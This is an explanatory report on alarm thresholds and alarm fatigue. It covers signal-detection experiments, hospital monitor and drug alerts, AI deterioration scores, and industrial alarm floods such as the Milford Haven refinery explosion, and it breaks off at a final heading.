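*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that the best threshold for a machine alone is not generally the best for the machine and person together. Designers usually set it for the machine alone. The paper modelled the machine and person as two detectors with partly overlapping, noisy evidence. When the machine raises an alarm, the person may examine the data and confirm or reject it. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the machine's threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring. Sorkin and Woods concluded that adjusting the machine to the person's workload could greatly improve performance.

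Gadala and colleagues illustrate this with a smoke alarm that responds to tiny amounts of smoke. It detects more fires than a less sensitive alarm, but if people stop reacting to it, more of them may come to harm. What matters is

events dealt with = events flagged × share of alarms that people answer

The table applies this to the worked example, which has 100 real events in 10,000 cases. It assumes that people can't check alarms and that the share of alarms they answer equals the share that are true.

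| Threshold on raw score | Events flagged | Share of alarms true, and answered | Events dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84 | 5% | 4.3 |
| 1.8 (best for the machine alone) | 58 | 14% | 8.1 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 33% | 10.3 |
| 3.0 | 16 | 54% | 8.6 |

Raising the threshold from 1.8 to 2.5 nearly halves the number of events the machine flags, yet people deal with more events overall. Above 2.5, the machine misses so many events that people's better response to alarms can't make up for it. All of these results fall well short of the 58 events people would deal with if they answered every alarm at the original threshold. Making alarms easy to check, or showing people why alarms that are usually false are still worth answering, could therefore do more good than changing the threshold.

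Raising the threshold from 1.8 to 2.5 also helps only if people then answer about 1.9 times as large a share of alarms as before. If they already answer more than 53%, the share cannot rise that much, and the higher threshold just adds misses.

A reviewer who checks every alarm carefully is a reason to lower the threshold, because a false alarm then takes up only the time needed to check it. If the loss from a check is a fifth of the loss from an unneeded action and the reviewer is always right, the best threshold in this example is 1.0, compared with 1.8 for the same detector acting alone and about 2.5 with people who respond to alarms in proportion to their predictive value.

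Experiments that varied the threshold have mostly favoured low ones. In 2007, researchers moved an alarm's threshold along its ROC curve in two experiments with 84 and 48 students, who also had other tasks to do. When the workload was light, students responded fastest to true alarms from the system with the highest threshold. But overall performance was best with a low threshold, because the extra misses at the high threshold outweighed the faster responses.

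Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found the same with student pilots, who watched for aircraft on a collision course while doing a tracking task. One group of 12 had an alert that made as many misses as false alarms. Another 12 had an alert with a lower threshold, which made four false alarms for every miss. The second group had a higher d′ for detecting these aircraft (3.4 against 1.9) and about 11% less tracking error, though it sometimes responded more slowly. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain such a large gain in detection, but part of it may have come from the slower responses, which gave the aircraft's paths time to become clearer.

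These results are consistent with the example above because, even with the lower threshold, about 70% of the pilots' alerts were true, and at that level most people answer nearly every alarm. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to very rare events, where most alarms are false and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger. It is sensible to start from the threshold that is best for the machine alone and measure the share of true alarms that people answer. If that share is low and people can't be persuaded to answer more alarms, a higher threshold is worth trying.

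The best threshold can also differ between users. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct texts with a simulated spell-checker, which marked possible mistakes at either a low or a high threshold. The tool made the same total number of errors at both thresholds, so only the mix of misses and false alarms changed. On easy texts, good editors left 30% fewer errors with the low threshold, while weaker editors did better with the high one. On difficult texts, weaker editors did better with the low threshold, and the choice of threshold made almost no difference to good editors.

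The evidence that ability alone changes the best threshold is thin, since only one of eight statistical tests supported it. The evidence that ability and difficulty together change it is stronger, with three of four tests supporting it. Still, the results don't give designers a rule they could use elsewhere, and Gadala and colleagues use collision warnings to explain why. Novice drivers miss more hazards than experts, which favors a lower threshold for them, but they may also brake dangerously at false alarms, which favors a higher one. To find out which effect is larger, designers have to test their own system with its intended users.

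### Letting users set the threshold

Some products let users adjust the threshold. One breast cancer detection tool offers nine combinations of settings. Users know things about their situation that a manufacturer doesn't, but they are not good at choosing thresholds. In the spell-checker experiment, the 35 participants who had a preference between versions of the tool were no more likely than chance to prefer the one with which they made fewer errors. People who did well on a separate spelling test chose no better than the rest.

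In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of a system that flagged faulty products. The students knew the base rate and the penalty for each kind of error, and could change the threshold after every ten products. They usually moved it in the right direction but not far enough, and practice didn't correct this. When the larger penalty switched from misses to false alarms, the likelihood ratio at the threshold should have risen by a factor of 5.8, but on average it rose by a factor of about 1.6.

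Students did better when they could see the predictive values, meaning how often a red or green signal would be right, for each threshold they considered. The group shown these values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for the group shown the hit rate and false-alarm rate and 11.8 for the group given no extra information. It adjusted almost correctly to changes in the base rate but still responded too little to changes in the penalties.

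Users can also move a threshold the wrong way. Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Lehto and colleagues in which about 30% of adjustments moved the threshold away from the setting that would have maximized expected value. The participants still did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. One reason may be that total cost changes little near the best threshold, as in the worked example. With rare events and very unequal costs, the same mistake could matter much more.

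Users like having control even when it doesn't improve their results. In a study of forecasting software, people were more satisfied when they could choose the model, but their forecasts were no more accurate on average because some chose badly. It might be safer to ask users how many needless alarms they would accept to catch one more real event, then calculate the threshold from their answer. Developers could also limit the threshold to a range they have tested and show users how many alarms to expect each day.

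### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In the worked example, the alarm sounds the same whether the probability of a real event is 5% or 80%. A graded alarm has several levels, such as amber for "possible" and red for "likely", so that people can save their fastest response for the strongest warnings. In principle this should reduce the cry-wolf effect, because a false amber alarm doesn't have to make people doubt a red one.

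Experiments have found mixed benefits from graded advice. Bartlett and McCarley cite six studies in which people did better with it than with yes-or-no advice, and two in which they didn't. In a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, a four-level alarm improved people's responses to the alarms when a separate tracking task was difficult, but didn't improve their tracking. In Bartlett and McCarley's own experiments, participants did about equally well whether the aid showed the strength of its evidence or just named a colour.

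Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level alert with both groups of pilots. It didn't improve overall conflict detection in either group. In the first group, average tracking error was 7% higher with the three-level alert than with the two-level alert. In the second, visual three-level alerts slowed responses when the tracking task was hard.

The extra level may have caused some of these problems by adding alarms. In the first group, the three-level version gave 58 alerts and the two-level version gave 46, and only about half of the "maybe" alerts were about real conflicts. The pilots also had to respond to both kinds of alert in much the same way, by looking at the display and judging whether the aircraft would come too close. A middle level might be more useful if it called for a different, less disruptive response. For example, it could add a case to a list for review within the hour,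 while the top level interrupts someone at once.

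## Alarm fatigue and overrides in hospitals

Nurses and doctors respond to two main kinds of alarm. Bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen looks abnormal, and hospital software displays alerts when someone opens a record or orders a drug. Few alarms of either kind need action, but ignoring one that does can kill a patient, so hospitals are a harder test of alarm fatigue than experiments with students.

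### How often bedside monitors sound

The fullest count of monitor alarms comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which covers every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients' monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from one of their monitors about every four minutes.

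Four nurse researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. They called this a "false positive rate", but like the tornado figure, it is the share of alarms that were false. That share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. In one case, a patient's movement, perhaps from brushing their teeth, looked like a dangerous rhythm in six of the seven heart signals. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but the bedside screen didn't display it.

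A few patients can produce a large share of the alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off more than 30,000 alarms, partly because their heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute and the alarm limit was 130. Raising that limit to 150 and turning the irregular-heartbeat alarm into a silent message would have prevented most of these alarms.

Researchers have counted fewer alarms in other units, partly because they counted different things. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) recorded about 60 critical alarms per baby per day in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, leaving out less urgent ones. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit. Pumps, ventilators and other equipment produced 199 of these, so a count of monitor alarms alone can miss nearly half of the alarms staff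 hear.

### False, technical and not actionable

An alarm can be useless for several reasons. A technical alarm signals a problem with the equipment, such as a loose wire. A false alarm signals something that isn't happening to the patient. A true alarm may still need no action, because the problem is harmless or has already passed. The table shows how much the distinction between true alarms and alarms that need action matters.

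| Alarms counted | Share that were true | Share that needed action |
|---|---|---|
| Fast ventricular rhythm, adult intensive care | 13% | 0.3% |
| All patient alarms, children's intensive care | 76% | 13% |
| All patient alarms, general children's ward | 39% | 1% |

The first row comes from Drew and colleagues. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, 502 were true. Guidelines recommend drug treatment only if the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, only 12 episodes lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening. The other rows come from Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, whose 2015 video study is described below.

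Reviews often blur these categories. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) repeats a common figure that up to 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same range for alarms that need no intervention, shortly after citing a study in which 71% of alarms were valid. Both figures can be right, since a valid alarm often needs no intervention, but readers who take 85–99% as the share of false alarms will blame the sensors for a problem often caused by the alarm limits.

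*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found that the share of alarms needing attention or action ranged from less than 1% to 36% across the original studies. The share was 20–36% on adult wards and at most 26% in adult intensive care.

Researchers also disagree about who should decide whether an alarm mattered. Bonafide and colleagues had reviewers watch the video, and counted an alarm as actionable if staff should have responded but didn't. Joshi and colleagues counted an alarm as relevant if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. Under that definition, an alarm that an exhausted nurse wrongly ignores counts as irrelevant, so alarm fatigue could make a monitor look worse than it is.

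Hospitals need separate figures for technical alarms, false alarms, and true alarms that need no action, because the remedies differ. Better electrodes reduce technical alarms, and better software reduces false ones. To reduce the third kind, the hospital has to change the alarm limit or lengthen the delay before the alarm sounds.

### Does exposure slow nurses down?

Accident reports show that staff sometimes miss important alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Lewandowska and colleagues cite 98 US incidents between January 2009 and June 2012 in which staff responded wrongly or late, 80 of them fatal. These cases don't show how often staff miss important alarms, or whether earlier alarms caused them to.

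In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours as they cared for 40 patients in a children's hospital. When an alarm sounded in a room with no staff, the researchers measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. The table groups these alarms by how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

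| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after the heaviest exposure. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. This is only a correlation. The top group in intensive care contained 27 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. Busy periods could both bring more alarms and keep nurses away. Nurses may also have responded slowly because they knew that a particular child's monitor sounded constantly for no reason.

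A larger study by the same group raises doubts about the simplest explanation, that needless alarms make nurses slower to respond. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes video of 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms. Only 50, or 0.4%, needed action. After adjustment for other factors, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

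Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for deadly heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed action, and 10.7 if not. They were much faster when they had only one patient (3.5 minutes, against 10.6 for nurses with more than two) and when no family member was in the room. Responses became 15% slower with each hour of a shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*.

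This looks more like nurses estimating the probability that an alarm matters than growing numb to noise. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for the others. Experienced nurses may have learned over years that most alarms need no response, which would be a slower form of alarm fatigue, or they may be better at recognizing which alarms can wait. The study included only 50 actionable alarms, so it provides little evidence for favoring one explanation over the other.

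Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, which followed ten newborns for about 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for 26% of critical alarms. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. The odds rose 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded faster to unstable babies than to babies with chronic illnesses.

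The 26% response rate may overstate how often nurses ignored alarms. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds, before a nurse could have walked to the room. Nurses could also check the baby's readings on a screen elsewhere, and the cameras didn't record those checks. The study didn't test whether earlier alarms made nurses slower to respond.

There is little evidence from adult wards. The 2016 review describes a study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues in which nurses took 58 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The number of false alarms did not affect response time. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers still don't know how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue and don't agree on how to measure it. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*,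 a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more fatigue than those who worked fewer.

Strong evidence shows that nurses answer many alarms late and that they answer sooner when an alarm seems likely to matter. The evidence that exposure to alarms itself slows them is weaker. If nurses respond according to how likely an alarm is to be true, cutting needless alarms will help only once they learn that the remaining ones are more often true. Showing them the readings behind an alarm could help immediately. When Bonafide and colleagues filmed their first group of nurses in 2012 and 2013, the text messages sent to nurses' phones contained the room number and the word "monitor".

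### Overrides of drug and order alerts

Doctors dismiss most alerts that appear while they write orders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. Its own data cover 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 warnings about allergies and drug interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

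Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. If alerts overload people, clinicians should accept fewer when they get more alerts, more complicated patients or more work. If people become desensitized, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often later.

The results partly support the idea that overload lowers acceptance. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% at three reminders a visit would accept about 14% at four. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which a simple overload theory doesn't predict.

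Clinicians did not become less likely to accept six newly introduced reminders over time, but Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to a trial-recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. All of these results come from comparing clinicians who also differed in other ways. For example, those with more reminders may have had less useful ones.

Repeated alerts are still a sensible place to start. They made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings, and software could record that a doctor has already considered a warning for a particular patient. It should show the warning again if something relevant changes, such as the dose or a kidney test result, just as a muted sepsis alert should sound again when the score jumps.

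More recent work points to timing and relevance. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study of clinicians, one participant described opening a chart for a specific purpose and dismissing a prompt about something else. The same participant wanted an alert, which didn't exist, for when all of a patient's blood test results were back. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study's data are partly self-reported and come from a single point in time, so they can't show cause.

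### Why a high override rate doesn't prove error

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drug alerts should change the prescription. A doctor who overrides the other 900 has an override rate of 90% and makes no mistakes. A doctor who overrides 900 at random has the same rate but dismisses about 90 of the 100 alerts that mattered. A hospital can only tell the two doctors apart by checking which alerts they overrode.

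Nanji and colleagues reported in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014) that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, but the share was 92% for allergy alerts and only 12% for alerts about drug choice or dose in patients with kidney problems. A hospital with similar results should probably show fewer allergy alerts, and it should find out why doctors dismiss the kidney alerts.

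How software records responses can also make overrides look worse than they are. In the New York data, a reminder counted as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders. A doctor who closed the reminder and ordered the same test from another screen would be counted as overriding it. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs because the patient needs both, and then monitors the patient more closely, may also be recorded as overriding an alert.

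A low override rate could mean that doctors are accepting bad advice. Hospitals need to know both the share of important alerts that doctors act on and the share of unimportant ones that they dismiss, because a single override rate mixes the two. If the doctor is treated as a second detector, these shares are the doctor's hit rate and correct rejection rate.

### What reduces alarms, and what it misses

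Widening the limits is the most direct way to reduce alarms. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* describes a 1997 randomized trial in a surgical recovery room. Lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but the share of patients whose oxygen was truly low for more than a minute rose from 2% to 6%.

The expected-cost rule describes this trade-off. Suppose each patient sets off 10 alarms at the old limit (an invented figure). The new limit then avoids about 150 alarms for each extra patient who spends more than a minute short of oxygen. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the lack of oxygen does and how nurses use the time they save.

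A short delay removes alarms for problems that correct themselves. Data from the same trial suggested that waiting 15 seconds would reduce alarms about as much as the lower limit did, though staff would learn later of sudden, severe drops in oxygen. In San Francisco, 91% of alarms for a change in the heart signal that can indicate poor blood supply ended within a minute. Doctors diagnose poor supply from this signal only if the change lasts at least a minute, so a one-minute delay would remove few useful alarms. A 30-second delay for ventricular tachycardia would be far more dangerous, because the episodes that lasted that long were the life-threatening ones.

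Better sensors can reduce alarms without this trade-off, because they improve the evidence. Changing the electrodes on patients' skin every day cut alarms by 46% at one hospital. In a randomized study, disposable wires led to 29% fewer alarms about lost or disconnected signals than reusable wires did.

Some of the largest reductions in alarms come from programmes that changed several things at once. A children's ward cut alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day by adjusting limits and delays, changing electrodes daily and taking patients off monitors sooner. It reported no missed emergencies, which is encouraging, but emergencies on a ward are rare. If a ward had 20 during a study and missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

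Another hospital monitored the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward, using wide alarm limits and delays. Alarms averaged only four per patient per day, and rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. This shows that a hospital can monitor more patients without overwhelming the staff, but not that wide limits alone are safe, because monitoring on the ward greatly increased at the same time.

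Hospitals often call graded alarms "tiered". The monitors in San Francisco already had four levels, and most alarms were at the lowest, a silent message, but the rest still produced 187 sounds per bed per day. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Paterno and colleagues compared drug interaction alerts at two hospitals. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital where the software sorted them by severity and 10% at the hospital where it showed them all in the same way. Doctors at the first hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, but the software didn't let them override those, so their acceptance of those alerts doesn't show that tiers changed their judgement.

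Nurses also adjust alarms themselves. Lu and colleagues interviewed 15 intensive care nurses in Taiwan, one of whom had learned to set wider limits for stable patients but not for those in danger. This nurse was in effect using different thresholds for different base rates, which makes sense if the nurse is right about which patients are stable. Training may help with such judgements. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 39% to 47% after they received a manual. More than half were still silenced, ignored or answered late.

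### Alerts that changed what happened to patients

Hospitals also use scores that combine many measurements to predict whether a patient will deteriorate. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who can go to any ward. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues that when rescues fail, it is usually because the team relies on ward staff to notice a problem and call. Sending an automated alert straight to the team removes that step.

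Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested automated notifications in two ward areas of a British hospital, using abnormal vital signs rather than an AI score. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study simply compared results before and after the system was introduced, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the difference.

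*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger study, in which nurses at a remote centre screened alerts. They reviewed the records of patients whose score crossed a threshold, then contacted the hospital's rapid response team. The programme started at different times in 19 California hospitals. The risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower than for similar patients at hospitals where the programme hadn't started yet. The staggered start makes this stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, since a general improvement in care would have shown up in both groups.

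The other two studies used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from the company behind the sepsis model discussed earlier. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) looked at four wards where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to discuss the patient together. It used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below, who should be nearly the same apart from the alert. The alert reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response call, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

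That design measures the benefit of an alert for a patient right at the cut-off, which is what a designer needs to know to set the threshold. Here, about 10 alerts prevented one emergency. If discussing 10 patients uses fewer hospital resources than one emergency, the threshold is probably too high, because patients just below it would benefit too. But the confidence interval runs from 5 alerts to 125, so the wards would need more data before changing the threshold.

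The most recent study covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarizes the results, which Nahass and colleagues published in July 2026. The system recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and notified the rapid response team directly when the score reached the highest category. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The team was involved in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

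The drop from 23.1% to 18.6% is a 24% fall in the odds of death. After adjustment for patients' risk, the fall was 18%, so part of the drop probably came from differences between the patients. The hospitals trained staff and added alerts to patients' records at the same time. Nahass and colleagues attribute the benefit to the whole programme, and they can't tell from their data how much came from the direct notifications.

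### Does it matter more who gets the alert?

The Epic index isn't especially accurate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early-warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The index had an AUC of 0.81, slightly lower than the 0.83 of the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand. If hospitals can reduce deaths with a score like this, how staff respond to its alerts must matter a great deal.

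Suppose a score flags 60% of deteriorating patients in time, and busy ward staff act on half of the alerts, so they reach 30% of deteriorating patients. A dedicated team that acts on 90% of alerts would reach 54%. Changing the threshold could not bring the ward staff up to that level, because they would reach only 50% even if the system flagged every deteriorating patient.

The best threshold also depends on who gets the alert. A needless visit by a critical-care team takes several specialists away from other patients, so alerts to the team should have a higher threshold than alerts to a nurse already on the ward. The New Jersey hospitals sent only the highest category to the team. In California, the remote nurses reviewed alerts first, so the threshold could be lower without sending every false alarm to a ward.

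| Study | Who received the alert | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbe and colleagues | Rapid response team | Before and after | Deaths 8.1% to 6.5% |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, then the team | Hospitals that started later | 16% lower risk of death |
| 2024 discontinuity study | Ward nurses and doctors | Just above and just below the threshold | 10.4 points fewer emergencies |
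| Nahass and colleagues | Rapid response team | Before and after | Deaths 23.1% to 18.6% |

All four studies found a benefit, including the one that relied on ward staff, so notifying a team directly isn't essential. In each, a particular group of people had an agreed job to do when the alert came. None of the studies kept the threshold the same and changed only who received the alert. A hospital could test whether the recipient matters by randomly assigning wards to each arrangement at the same threshold.

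The studies also treat calls to the team differently. In the 2024 study, a call counted as a bad outcome that early treatment on the ward might prevent. In New Jersey, more calls were part of the plan. A hospital that uses the number of calls to judge its alerts should first decide whether it wants more calls or fewer.

### What nurses say about AI alerts

Nurses' accounts are less favourable than these results. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026), Nevada nurse Adam Hart recalls a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Hospital protocol called for a rapid infusion of fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not cope, and refused a direct instruction to start the infusion. A doctor stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

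The alert may well have been correct about the sepsis, but the danger came from tying the alert to one fixed treatment. As in breast screening, a score that justifies a closer look may not justify treatment, and some patients need a different treatment even when the diagnosis is certain.

Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, describes a wearable sensor that alerted nurses to a change in vital signs without identifying which sign had changed. Beebe followed up on many alerts without finding a problem. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year and said that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. According to Beebe, nurses were already noticing the sickest patients before the device did. Even an accurate alert is useless if staff already know about the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*,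 a 2026 review, suggests that the experience is common. Of 48 studies that examined alerts from such devices, 30 reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and 14 reported positive ones.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at another Californian hospital, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to check every alert at the bedside, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. An alert that is right half the time is very good by the standards of this field, but the harm from a false alarm depends on what the nurse would otherwise be doing, which on a short-staffed unit may be caring for someone sicker.

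*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a similar interruption. A fictional nurse, based on the combined experiences of real nurses, is about to check on one patient when a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another who might fall. She never learns the virtual nurse's name or location, so she can't ask how urgent the second patient's need is.

These accounts come from people who chose to speak to journalists and researchers, some of them active in unions, so they can't show how common such problems are. But they describe problems that studies of deaths and team calls don't measure. A hospital could measure some of them by recording what a nurse was doing when each alert arrived, whether the nurse already knew about the problem it flagged, and how long the check took.

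## Alarm floods and ignored warnings in industry and transport

In a refinery or a power station, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Even if nearly all of them are true, the operator may still not know what has gone wrong. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, get many alerts about situations they have already noticed or dealt with.

### How one fault becomes hundreds of alarms

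Control room operators monitor a plant using thousands of measurements, many of which have a limit that triggers an alarm. Engineers have usually set each limit separately, based on what would be abnormal for that one tank or pipe. If a feed pump stops, the flow drops below its limit, the level in the next vessel falls, a temperature climbs, and a second pump shuts down to prevent damage. Equipment farther along then triggers more alarms. One stopped pump can therefore set off a hundred alarms, even if every limit is sensible.

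The order in which alarms go off is a poor guide to the cause. An alarm with a tight limit on a downstream vessel can go off before one with a loose limit on the pump that failed, and newer alarms soon push the first ones off the screen. Alarms that keep switching on and off make the cause even harder to find. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1984 finding that operators tend to acknowledge such alarms before working out what caused them, so a dangerous condition can develop in the meantime.

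*Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives the usual definition of an alarm flood. A flood starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The best-known alarm flood came before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit supplying them. Staff kept one unit running, the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

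An outlet valve on one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas to be burned and could not handle so much liquid. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded roughly five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until the evening of 26 July. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

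In the last 11 minutes, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as "high" priority, although many were only for information, so the priorities were little help. HSE also found that the screens gave no overview of the process. An overview might have shown that liquid was entering a vessel but not leaving it, which no single alarm could reveal.

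Besides the alarms, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed for risk, and the attempt to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of noticing the closed valve during those five hours, though the valve would still have been closed. HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish and limiting alarms to a number that an operator can monitor. It added that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm.

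### Alarm management

Two documents shape current practice. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a group of industrial companies. Its latest edition is the fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is a standard published by the International Society of Automation. Under the definition in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), an alarm must indicate a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", which excludes much of what control systems announce.

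Engineers apply this by going through the alarms and writing down what the operator should do about each and how long that takes. Messages that require no action belong in a log. For the others, the response time determines the alarm limit. Suppose a vessel overflows at 95% full and its level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute. If the operator needs five minutes to respond and the level keeps rising for another minute after that, the alarm has to sound by 83%.

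Two settings deal with chattering, in which a reading hovers around its limit and sets off the alarm repeatedly. A deadband makes the alarm turn off at a different level from the one that triggers it, such as on at 83% and off at 81%. A short delay before the alarm sounds, like those on hospital monitors, also helps, but it leaves the operator less time to respond, so a 30-second delay in this example means lowering the limit to 82%.

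Neither setting prevents a flood of alarms that are all real and persistent. In that case, engineers suppress alarms that follow from other alarms. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* mentions hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" one sounds, silencing equipment that is out of service, and highlighting the first alarm in a group. Operators can also temporarily silence, or "shelve", an alarm.

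The guides also limit how many alarms get each priority and set maximum alarm rates. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* lists typical targets and the levels at which a plant should act.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | over 3 |
| 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
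| Share of alarms with high priority | about 5% | over 15% |
| Share from the 10 most frequent alarms | 1–5% | over 20% |

The 1% target still allows long periods of flooding. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so a console can meet the target and still have more than ten alarms in 43 of them. That is about seven hours, which could be the only hours that month when the operator really needed the alarms.

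### How well founded the benchmarks are

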